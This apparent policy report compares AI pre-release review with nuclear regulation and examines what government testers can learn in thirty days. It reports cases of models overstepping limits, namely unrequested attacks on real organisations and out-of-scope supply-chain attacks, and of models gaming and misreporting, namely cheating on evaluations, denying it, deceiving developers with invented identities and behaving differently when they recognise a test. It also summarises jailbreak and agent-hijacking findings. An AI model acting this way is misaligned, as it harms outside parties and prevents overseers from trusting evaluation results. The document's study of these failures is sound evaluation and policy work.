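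The NRC is also becoming less independent. AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence* describes how the White House gave its budget office oversight of the agency's rulemaking in 2025 and then ordered faster licensing. Nuclear power is being sped up partly to supply electricity to AI data centres. Because the NRC has changed over time, people who cite it as a model for AI should probably specify which period they mean.

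### Information that is secret from the start

Information is ordinarily classified only when an official decides to classify it, but the Atomic Energy Act restricts nuclear information without any such decision. It defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, or the use of that material to produce energy, except for anything the government has declassified. The government reads the law as covering even a bomb design that a private citizen works out at home with no access to secrets, so people often call such information "born secret".

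The main test of that idea came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist without a security clearance, had pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works from public sources, interviews and tours of weapons plants. He wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, arguing that official secrecy was stifling debate about nuclear weapons. The Energy Department concluded that parts of the draft contained Restricted Data and offered to rewrite them. The magazine refused, and the government sued to stop it from publishing them.

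In *United States v. Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication of Morland's article on 9 March and granted a longer injunction on 26 March. American courts very rarely stop publication in advance. Eight years earlier, the Supreme Court had refused to block newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren distinguished the two cases partly because the Pentagon Papers were historical, while the article described a weapon that a country might still build. The Atomic Energy Act also expressly allowed the government to seek an injunction, and no such law had applied to the Pentagon Papers. Finally, he compared publication to revealing troop movements in wartime, which the Supreme Court had suggested in 1931 that a court could prevent.

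Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industrial effort, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one faster. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously harm free speech, while wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He based much of his decision on that difference, though he also found it likely that publication would do the country direct and irreparable harm.

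The injunction lasted about six months. During the case, a researcher found reports with sensitive weapons information on the open shelves of a public library at Los Alamos, where the government had put them by mistake. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, worked out his own account of the bomb and sent it in a long letter to a senator, with copies to newspapers. A newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed the letter on 16 September, and the government dropped its case the next day. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November. The appeals court never ruled, so nobody knows whether it would have upheld the injunction or the idea of born-secret information.

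The government could restrain one publisher, but other people still derived the same thing. The lawsuit probably made matters worse, because it suggested that Morland had got something right. Secrecy also hadn't stopped the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France from testing hydrogen bombs before 1979.

This lesson applies best to AI training methods. If one researcher finds a better method, others may well find it too, and a born-secret rule would have to silence universities and companies in many countries. The lesson applies less well to a model's weights, the billions of numbers that nobody can work out by reasoning alone. Keeping the weights secret denies others that particular model, although a rival with enough money and chips can still train a comparable one.

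Publishing a model's weights could also do more immediate harm than publishing a bomb design. A reader of Morland's article still needed plutonium, and nobody is publicly known to have built a bomb with its help. Someone who downloads a model's weights needs only computers to run it. So the government would have a stronger reason to stop a developer from publishing dangerous weights than it had to stop the article in 1979, but it would first need a law like the Atomic Energy Act. That Act arguably already covers one narrow case, a new bomb design that a model works out for a user, because Restricted Data doesn't depend on who produced it.

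### A secret standard with a public outline

The United States has held private nuclear plants to a partly secret security standard for decades, although nobody approves new drugs or tests car safety by secret methods, as Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* points out.

The standard, called the design basis threat, is the attack that a plant must be able to withstand. The NRC publishes it in general terms. The version adopted in 2007, 10 C.F.R. 73.1, describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or die, carry automatic weapons and explosives, and may have help from an insider. They may come in several groups, by land or water, with a vehicle bomb. The rule also covers cyberattacks.

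The NRC withholds the number of attackers, their exact weapons and the size of the bomb. Most of this is "Safeguards Information", a legal category separate from classified information. Plant staff can see it without a security clearance if they need it for their work and pass a background check. The company therefore knows exactly what its plant must withstand, while the public has only a rough idea.

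At least once every three years, the NRC tests each plant with a mock attack. The mock attackers carry laser weapons and try to reach a full set of equipment whose loss could damage the reactor core. If they succeed, the plant's defence has failed, and the company has to fix the weakness. The law requires the NRC to report the results and any repairs to Congress every year, in classified and unclassified versions. The public version gives totals, such as the number of exercises and failed defences, without explaining how to get into a particular plant.

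Because the outline is public, people can argue about it. The consumer group Public Citizen sued over the NRC's decision to leave attacks from the air out of the standard. It lost in 2009, but it was able to bring the case without seeing any secret information.

The secret part has had problems that an AI regulator could easily repeat. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found in 2006 that NRC staff had dropped some proposed requirements after hearing from industry. It said this made it look as if the NRC had considered what companies were willing to defend against, not just what terrorists might do. Around the same time, the industry hired Wackenhut, a security firm that also supplied the guards at many of the plants, to supply the mock attackers.

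Even so, this arrangement is much more open than the unpublished US framework for AI. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests something close to the nuclear approach, in which officials would keep their tests classified but publish a list of the abilities that trigger a review.

A design basis threat would suit the protection of weights particularly well. A public rule could require developers to withstand a skilled foreign intelligence service with help from one employee. The government could give developers the details privately and send a team to try to steal a dummy file. RAND's five security levels are already a rough version of such a rule. The approach is less useful for judging what a model can do, because NRC inspectors test a plant's defences against an attack defined in advance, while reviewers of a new model are partly looking for abilities nobody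 has thought of.

### Chips instead of uranium

The closest AI equivalent of fissile material is probably the advanced chips that companies use for training. Only a few firms make them, they are expensive, and inspectors can count them. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the Biden-era rules, would take roughly 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips about three months at 40% of full speed. A company can't easily hide that many chips or the electricity they use.

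Under a plan published by the campaign group ControlAI, a developer would need a licence to train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, and a data centre would need one if it could perform more than 10¹⁷ operations per second, which about 100 H100 chips can do. A data centre just over the limit would need three years at full speed to train a model that required a licence, so the plan would cover many sites that pose little danger by themselves. Covering small sites makes sense if the worry is that someone might spread a large training run over many of them, but it would also make a lot of work for the regulator.

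The United States already tries to track chips, with mixed success. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites records released in November showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, though none had shipped by then. Officials could produce such a figure because chips are countable. But Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, over suspected smuggling, and the department only recently addressed a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips abroad. Nvidia now plans to require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are.

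These controls are weaker for chips than for plutonium. The amount of plutonium a bomb needs depends mostly on physics and doesn't change much from year to year, but researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. As a result, the models that fall below any fixed computing threshold gradually become more dangerous. The same chips can also train a weather model or run a shop's customer service, and counting chips doesn't reveal how they are used.

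Chip controls also do little once a model exists. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and a thief who stole the weights could probably run the model on a few servers. So chip controls could slow the next frontier model, or at least help the government find out who is building one, but they can't replace a decision about whether to release it.

### A hazard scale for AI

The unsigned *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) argues that the United States should treat AI the way it treats nuclear materials, dangerous pathogens and weapons. Under the proposal, federal agencies and the national laboratories would sort models into published hazard levels and set safeguards for each. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would have six months to produce them.

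Federal examiners would also work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, as they do at nuclear plants and large banks. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would check safeguards during development. The proposal limits them to national security, so they would stay out of content moderation and business decisions. Contractors that supply AI for high-risk military work would have to disclose known risks, and could face liability if they knowingly hid serious ones. The proposal doesn't specify whether an examiner could stop a release, which is a large gap.

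The hazard scale draws on the Energy Department's system, which sorts its nuclear facilities into three main categories. An accident at a category 1 facility could seriously affect people beyond the site, one at a category 2 facility could seriously affect people elsewhere on the site, and one at a category 3 facility would have only local effects. For categories 2 and 3, officials mostly go by how much radioactive material the facility holds. They divide the amount of each substance by a published threshold for the category and add up the results. If the total reaches 1, the facility falls into that category. For example, a building with 50% of the threshold amount of one substance and 60% of the threshold amount of another has a total of 1.1, so it meets the cutoff.

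Nobody can do a similar calculation for AI, because a model has no inventory to add up. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed another plan for federal AI rules and found that the plan's tests for severe risks and measures of loss of control relied on methods that don't yet exist, and that it expected to take years to develop. If that is right, agencies could publish a hazard scale in six months but might not be able to place a given model on it reliably.

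Officials would also have to use the scale constantly. They can assign a virus to a biosafety level and leave it there for decades, but every new AI model would need its own rating. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) points out that OpenAI rated GPT-4o as low risk for weapons of mass destruction and, about seven months later, rated o1 as medium risk.

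Still, companies already rate their own models on scales they wrote themselves. A rough public scale could improve on that, even if officials had to revise it every year, because the same rules would at least apply to every company. The examiners seem to be the stronger half of the proposal because they could start by checking whether a company keeps its own promises, even before the scale is perfected.

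### Private companies and a disputed hazard

The *Foreign Affairs* essay argues that nuclear history can offer inspiration but shouldn't serve as a template. Inspectors can track nuclear material much better than they can track the components of AI. Governments built nuclear weapons and still control them tightly, while private companies build AI under commercial pressure and move faster than governments can regulate them. Nuclear technology has fairly few uses, whereas AI is spreading through nearly every industry. The essay also warns that the comparison gives nuclear controls too much credit, since their success is still debated. North Korea, for example, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then left it and built a bomb.

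These points are strong arguments against an IAEA for AI but weaker ones against an NRC for AI, because the NRC has regulated private companies for fifty years. But an electric utility doesn't lose its customers because a competitor finished a reactor two months earlier, and many utilities can recover the cost of safety through regulated prices. AI developers have neither protection, so they have more reason to resist a slow regulator.

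People also disagree much more about what AI might do. Engineers know how a reactor core melts and have seen it happen. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, note that early risk analyses for nuclear systems established levels of risk that society came to accept, while governments have yet to agree on any for AI. Regulators could still act before there is agreement. The United States had already licensed dozens of reactors by 1975, when the first full study of the odds of a serious reactor accident came out. Regulators had required each plant to survive a list of specified accidents. An AI regulator could similarly list forbidden outcomes, such as a model escaping from a test, though the list would surely miss some.

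The essay also makes a political argument that is harder to answer: AI has had no equivalent of the atomic bombings of 1945, and models breaking out of tests are too remote from most people's lives to create lasting pressure for oversight. But civilian nuclear regulation didn't depend only on the bombings. The NRC extended its resident inspector program to every operating plant after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which caused no known deaths.

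## What can reviewers find out in thirty days?

In thirty days, reviewers can often show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but they can rarely rule it out. In that time, they have to get secure access to the model, find the setup in which it performs best, test its abilities and safeguards, and compare the results with a threshold. Most of the public evidence on how this works comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which publishes many of its results and reports some of its mistakes.

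### Getting access to the model

The version of a model that customers use is a poor guide to its capabilities, because its safeguards may block the tasks reviewers care about most. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that developers frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced safeguards or none. CAISI's agreements also allow tests in classified environments, with help from experts at other agencies.

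A strong hacking model without safeguards is dangerous even in a laboratory. In one exercise, AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks, for 122 runs in total, and left internet access on because a capable human attacker would have it. Agents took sustained action against real people and organisations, though nobody had asked them to. Mythos 5 pursued a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that the target relies on. The agents ran in virtual machines, which kept them away from AISI's own systems but did not protect anyone outside.

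AISI has since tightened the security of its tests, though it says some of that work remains. It ran its most recent network test without internet access. This is safer, but the results may understate what a model could do for an attacker who can look things up and download tools.

### Finding its best performance

Models process text in small pieces called tokens, and testers usually cap how many a model may use on a task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says the institute allows 2.5 million tokens per task in its short hacking exercises and up to 100 million on its simulated networks. Scores on the networks were still rising when models reached the higher cap. Under the lower cap, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did not reliably solve one of the six longest exercises, but it solved that exercise on every attempt once AISI removed the cap, so a reviewer who kept the cap would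 have underestimated the model.

The result also depends on the scaffold, the software around a model that lets it run commands and keep notes. AISI uses a simple one so it can compare models over time, and accepts that this understates what they can do. An attacker with a few months might build a better one. Reviewers can never be sure they have found the best setup, so their results are a minimum estimate of what a model can do.

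Testers can also overstate a model's abilities if it cheats. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal by breaking a task's rules or going outside its scope. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked computers that were not the target and probed the scoring software for answers. Every model AISI checked tried to cheat at least sometimes. The Decoder gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. In one case, a setup error had made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems.

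Asking a model whether it cheated doesn't work well, because models often failed to admit it or described the shortcut as allowed. AISI's staff instead read the records of the runs and use another AI model to help find suspicious ones. This takes time, since a typical run of GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's hardest network used 73 million tokens. AISI warns that pressure to keep up with fast releases may leave evaluators too little time for these checks. Cheating had already significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

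### Testing what it can do

The simplest hacking exercises are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. These test one skill at a time, so AISI also built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that this would take a human about 20 hours.

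AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the network attack test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The network had no defenders, and the model wasn't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but said it couldn't tell how the model would do against good defences.

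In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the same model had finished the first network in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. The difference could be luck. If two equally good models had ten attempts each and succeeded nine times in total, their scores would differ by at least three about 37% of the time. There was better evidence of improvement on a second network, Cooling Tower, which the newer version finished in 3 of 10 attempts and the earlier version had never finished.

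AISI's hardest network so far, Zero Energy, has much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute spent five months building it and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. In December AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in all 12 runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it completed and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Luck is unlikely to explain 12 successes in a row, because a model that succeeded three times in four would manage that only about 3% of the time.

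Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several flaws in the setup, though, including a badly configured router that gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Automated security software was running, but no human or AI defenders responded to the attack, and AISI had switched off a Windows protection that didn't work well in the simulation. The result is therefore strong evidence that these models can get through a fairly secure network on their own, but much weaker evidence that they could do it while a competent security team was watching.

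GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to solve Zero Energy. Reviewers with enough computers can do a dozen such runs in parallel within a few days, so thirty days is plenty of time to run a test like this, but not enough to build one. The quality of a short review therefore depends mostly on the tests that already exist when the model arrives, and those tests keep becoming too easy for the newest models.

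Biology is harder to test quickly than hacking, where reviewers can see whether the model broke into the target computer. Reviewers can give a model biology questions, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models already beat PhD-level experts at some of these, including questions about fixing failed laboratory work. But to find out whether a model would help an untrained person make something dangerous, researchers would have to watch people try to make a harmless equivalent in a laboratory. That would probably take more than a month.

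### What CAISI has published

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them of unreleased models, but most of its recent public results concern Chinese models that anyone can download. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated that the model was about eight months behind the best models. In July, it reported that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released the previous December. In a preliminary assessment, CAISI and AISI found that Kimi K3 was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models.

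These reports show that CAISI can compare models across a range of subjects, but not what it can learn about an unreleased American model in thirty days.

Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Cairncross was among the officials who told CAISI in June to stop publishing. The center kept testing, and its reports on Chinese models still came out in July, so the halt was either partial or short-lived for those models.

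### Testing the safeguards

Reviewers test safeguards by trying to get forbidden help from the model, some by hand and others with software that tries huge numbers of variations. In December 2025 the British government said that AISI had found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. But the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. With GPT-5.5, testers took about six hours to find a method that drew dangerous answers to every malicious request they had prepared, Digital Today reports.

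Fable 5 held up far better, since testers found no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours before its launch. Amazon found the narrow jailbreak that led to the June restriction, but the testers hadn't exactly failed, because they had been looking for a different kind of weakness.

Reviewers are also outnumbered. Suppose they spend 5,000 hours on a model before its release. If 100,000 people each use it for an hour on the first day, those users will have spent twenty times as many hours with it as the reviewers did. Most of them won't be trying to break anything, but they will phrase requests in ways no reviewer thought of, and a few will be skilled attackers.

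A reviewer who counts only successful attacks will push the developer to block more requests, including harmless ones. If 100 out of a million requests about computer security are malicious, a filter that catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones will stop 99 malicious requests and 9,999 harmless ones. Many of the people it turns away will be programmers trying to fix their own code. Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 also had the side effect of blocking harmless requests.

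Reviewers should measure wrongly blocked requests as well as successful attacks. They also need to repeat some of the work whenever the developer changes the filters, because an earlier good result may no longer hold.

### Comparing the result with a threshold

Even good test results don't settle whether a model has reached a threshold. Suppose the threshold were finishing The Last Ones in half of all attempts. Mythos Preview's 3 out of 10 in April would put it below the threshold, and the newer version's 6 out of 10 would put it above. But a model that succeeds half the time would score 3 or lower in about 17% of such tests. More runs would reduce the role of luck, but reviewers would still have to choose a token cap, and a higher cap alone might move the model above the threshold.

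Developers' own thresholds also rely on judgement. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes how the company decided that GPT-6 Astra met its highest level of cyber risk, "Critical". The model had built a complete web browser attack that took over the computer when someone opened a file. It had also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. The company made its decision by weighing these results together.

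That seems a reasonable way to use this kind of evidence, since a single dramatic success can matter more than an average score. But another group of experts might weigh the same results differently. Outsiders can at least argue with OpenAI's reasoning because the company published it, whereas the NSA's threshold is classified.

Reviewers also have to decide whether they are judging the model or the product. Without filters, Astra may perform tasks that put it over the June order's threshold, while the public version refuses them. The order bases that threshold on cyber capabilities, which suggests that the model is covered either way. The release decision depends much more on the safeguards.

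### Why a clean result proves little

In September AISI published the results of a test of GPT-6 Astra that it had run before the model's public release, with OpenAI's cyber filters off. The test was a simulated security exercise with a limited scope. In 29.2% of runs, Astra carried out a complete supply-chain attack on software outside that scope without being asked, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against correct security reviews.

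Astra often asked for permission before attacking. It got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval. A human supervisor who said no might have prevented some of the attacks. But Astra still occasionally attacked other systems even when AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope.

Reviewers' chance of seeing behaviour like this depends on how often it occurs and how many runs they do. If GPT-5.6 Sol attacks in 6.3% of runs, each run has a 93.7% chance of showing no attack. A reviewer with time for ten independent runs would then have about a 52% chance (0.937¹⁰) of seeing no attacks.

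| How often the behaviour occurs | Chance that 10 runs miss it | Chance that 50 runs miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29.2% of runs (GPT-6 Astra) | 3% | Almost none | 9 |
| 6.3% of runs (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 52% | 4% | 47 |
| 1% of runs | 90% | 61% | 299 |
| 0.1% of runs | 99% | 95% | 2,995 |

The last row matters for a popular model. If customers gave it a million long tasks, behaviour that occurred once in a thousand would turn up about a thousand times. Reviewers would need nearly 3,000 runs to have a good chance of seeing it before release. If each run cost $168, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, testing for one kind of behaviour in one scenario would cost about $500,000.

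The same arithmetic applies to GPT-5.5's clean record. As a rule of thumb, if reviewers see no attacks in *n* runs, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. With fifty clean runs, it could be as high as about 6%, which is close to the rate AISI found for GPT-5.6 Sol.

All of this assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use, and a model that recognises tests undermines both assumptions. AISI named this as the main limitation of its Astra results, because the model may have behaved differently after detecting signs of a simulation. It could have behaved better because it predicted that it would be graded, or worse because it predicted that nobody would get hurt. More runs don't help much, because if a model recognises the scenario every time, 3,000 clean runs may show only how it behaves when it recognises a test.

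Models are quite good at working out where they are. In April, AISI reported that it had placed an AI agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment and removed some of the clues to where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed part of the institute's research history. An update to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that the absence of observed failures in the company's own tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

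Tests can also be too easy to measure the newest models. Only six exercises in AISI's short-task suite take human experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even under the low token cap, so AISI could not tell how long a task would have to be before the model started to fail.

Finally, customers may soon be using a different version of the model from the one the reviewers saw. The two versions of Mythos Preview had the same name, but only the later one finished Cooling Tower. Customers also connect models to their own tools, files and accounts, and the reviewers probably didn't test those combinations. A review before release therefore needs follow-up, at least when the developer makes a large update.

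### Who has the staff and the computers

CAISI's budget for fiscal 2026 was $10 million, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds half of a two-year federal loan and puts CAISI's funding at about $15 million. This probably explains why Transformer says Britain's AISI has almost six times as much funding as CAISI, while the Associated Press says eight times. The two ratios imply that AISI has roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. It also has more than three times CAISI's staff.

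Hiring is also a problem. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee that the people who can test these models could easily earn more in private companies. CAISI has still hired some very good ones, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. A House bill would give the center $20 million a year, but its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks it will eventually need closer to $100 million.

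The difference in resources may already affect results. Transformer notes that the published reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI, though CAISI may have found some and reported them privately.

The NSA's ability to test models is harder to judge. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models" and was talking to developers about the voluntary tests. He did not confirm that any company had given it an unreleased model, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*. More recently, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likened the agency's role to "a secret regulatory regime". The comparison suggests the agency has become considerably more active, but doesn't indicate how many people it has for the work.

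One known weakness is a shortage of secure computing. Key4biz's *Chip AI, la Casa Bianca prepara 9 miliardi per l'intelligence*, citing The New York Times, reports that a shortage of advanced chips has limited the ability of the CIA and NSA to test or use the latest models on classified networks. Those networks can't connect to the public internet, so the agencies can't rent ordinary cloud computers. The White House has approved a $9 billion request for chips. Even if Congress provided the money at once, suppliers would need a long time to build secure data centres with enough power and cooling.

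Despite the shortage, the NSA could test a model on the developer's servers, and Mythos runs on older chips, though less well. But using the developer's servers may reveal the classified tests to the company, and getting the model to run on a classified network may take much of the thirty days.

### Why a short review can still be worthwhile

Reviewers may find a dangerous ability quickly, and a single success is hard to dismiss once they have ruled out cheating. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy on its first attempt. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thirty days is plenty of time to notice such a result, check it and tell the developer.

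Outsiders also find flaws that developers miss. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI first thought an attacker couldn't exploit them, but its experts then combined them with a trick that hijacks the AI agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user was logged in.

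CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent but attacked the product after release. Early access helped because the team had already learned how the system worked. This is a good argument for letting reviewers start before release and continue past day thirty.

Reviewers could work more efficiently by starting with failures that have already happened elsewhere. AISI found information from earlier incidents valuable when designing its supply-chain test. It doesn't yet have a good way to find entirely new kinds of failure, which it calls an urgent and open technical question.

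The Astra results also show why a second opinion is useful. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI said in its launch announcement that GPT-5.6 Sol had gone beyond its authorised target 48% of the time in the company's test, while Astra never had. AISI's test ranked the two models the other way round. Both results may be right, because the tests differed, but a customer who read only the announcement would have been much more reassured. At the rate AISI measured, nine runs would have given reviewers a 95% chance of seeing the problem.

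## What does keeping the framework secret protect, and what does it cost?

The US government publishes neither the terms of its pre-release review nor the findings, so the public can't use the review as a second opinion on a model. The government has said little about why it keeps them secret. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety*, the White House argues that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret because national security tests could contain classified information. That is a good reason to hide the tests, but a much weaker reason to hide who reviews a model, how long they take and what a company can do if it disagrees.

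### The case for secrecy

The best reason to hide a test is that models can learn the answers. Developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, so a published question may end up in the training data by accident. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang and colleagues wrote more than 1,000 new problems to match a popular public maths test. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, which suggests they had partly memorised the old ones, though the leading models showed little sign of this. Hacking tests are much harder to replace than school maths problems. AISI spent five months building its hardest simulated network, and a published solution could make it useless for testing later models.

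Companies may also cheat. Volkswagen knew how American regulators tested diesel cars, so it installed software that detected the test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Similarly, an AI developer that knew the government's hacking tests could train a model to fail them, hiding its ability to hack.

Publishing reviewers' findings can also be dangerous. If reviewers learned that a model already on sale could break into a common type of hospital network, criminals could learn from a public report which model to use, and foreign spies could learn which weights to steal. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) criticizes the June order but accepts that a classified benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and can't detect.

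Companies are also more candid when officials protect what they share. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the federal appeals court in Washington let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withhold safety reports that an industry group had given it voluntarily on the condition that they stay private. The court gave more protection to information that companies volunteer than to information they must hand over. AI developers may therefore have a stronger claim to secrecy under a voluntary review than under a mandatory one, though a 2019 Supreme Court decision narrowed the difference.

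The government relies on similar protection for GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that it announced on 14 July. A 2015 law shields companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats, and it shields that information from public disclosure. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) quotes a senior official who said GOLD EAGLE would be "fundamentally challenged" without that law. The government now cites the same law to withhold the framework, which seems a stretch because the framework is information the government gives to companies, and the law mainly protects information sent the other way.

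A private procedure is also easier to change. Officials who have reviewed only a few models will probably find that some of the tests they chose were wrong, and they can fix this quickly if nobody outside has planned around the old version. This is a decent reason to keep the text private for the first few months, but it gets weaker with every review.

Semafor defends the secrecy differently, arguing that the government has hardly anything to hide yet. Its columnist compares AI with the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which took decades of research and regulation to become safe. The columnist argues that nobody can truly certify a model as safe, that private companies know more about AI safety than officials do, and that the review is useful mainly because it gives the government early knowledge of what is coming. That knowledge could help with both cyberattack and defence, and the government would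 want to keep it private anyway.

The column is probably right about the state of the science. But the government can keep its head start by temporarily withholding findings, without hiding the procedure. If the seven-page framework contains little of substance, publishing it would do little harm beyond some embarrassment, which isn't a lawful reason to classify anything. Publication might also correct people who assume that a reviewed model is safe.

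### Who would gain from seeing what?

The secrecy covers at least the threshold for review, the test items, the results for a given model and the procedure. An adversary or a developer would gain something different from seeing each.

An adversary would learn very little from a general threshold, such as "can take over a defended corporate network without human help". OpenAI already publishes a comparable description of its own highest risk level. An adversary might learn more from a precise threshold, such as one that named systems the government considers easy to break into.

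A developer could use a public threshold to plan ahead, but also to stay just under it. If the limit were 10²⁶ computing operations, a company could stop at 9.9 × 10²⁵ and then improve the model with cheap additional training. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, warns about this kind of evasion. A threshold based on hacking ability is harder to evade, because a developer that makes its model worse at hacking has done roughly what the government wanted. A developer could try to make the model worse only during tests, but it would have to know what the tests look like, so keeping the test items secret makes it safer to publish the threshold.

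The case for secrecy is strongest for test items. Some may use unpatched software flaws, which attackers could exploit if the items were published. But if reviewers test a model on the developer's servers, the company can record every question, so reviewers need a supply of new items even if they never publish any. They could publish old items once the newest models solve them all and the flaws in them are patched. Outsiders could then judge whether the tests had been any good.

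How much a result reveals depends on its level of detail. The full record of a successful attack is close to a set of instructions. An adversary can learn from a score which model is worth stealing, although developers advertise much of that themselves, and AISI regularly publishes comparable scores. An adversary learns almost nothing from the fact that the government reviewed a particular version between two dates. Competitors and investors could infer from it that a new model is coming, but officials can avoid that by waiting until launch day to disclose the review. The developer needs the most detail because it has to fix the problem, yet the June order gives it no right to see its own result.

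The case for secrecy is weakest for the procedure. Knowing which office decides could help a spy choose a target, but the order already names the main agencies involved. A company that knew the deadline might answer questions slowly until time ran out, but officials could pause the clock while waiting for answers, as they do when reviewing encryption products. Otherwise, publishing the procedure would mostly help companies follow it.

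### What secrecy costs

Companies that officials didn't brief in August may not volunteer their models, because they don't know enough about what they would be agreeing to. Semafor reports this as an industry concern. If it happens, the government will get early notice from the few companies it already talks to but may miss a newcomer, which is a problem if the framework is meant to provide early notice.

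The uncertainty also affects businesses that build on other companies' models. Tom Chavez runs a San Francisco firm that founds and funds startups, and one of its products sends each customer's task to whichever frontier model suits it best. In *Declaration of Tom Chavez in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*, Chavez (2026) told the court in Protect Democracy's lawsuit that his firm now makes these decisions without knowing the rules. He said he had built companies under strict privacy laws and found that published rules even created new businesses, because startups could sell help with compliance. In more than 25 years, he said, he had never before had to invest under federal rules he couldn't read.

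Chavez was a witness for the side that wants the framework published, though he said nobody had paid him. His main example, the June restriction on Anthropic's models, is weak because the restriction came from export law. Officials had not yet finished the framework either, so reading it would not have warned him. Publishing the framework would reduce his uncertainty but wouldn't protect him from another letter from the Commerce Secretary.

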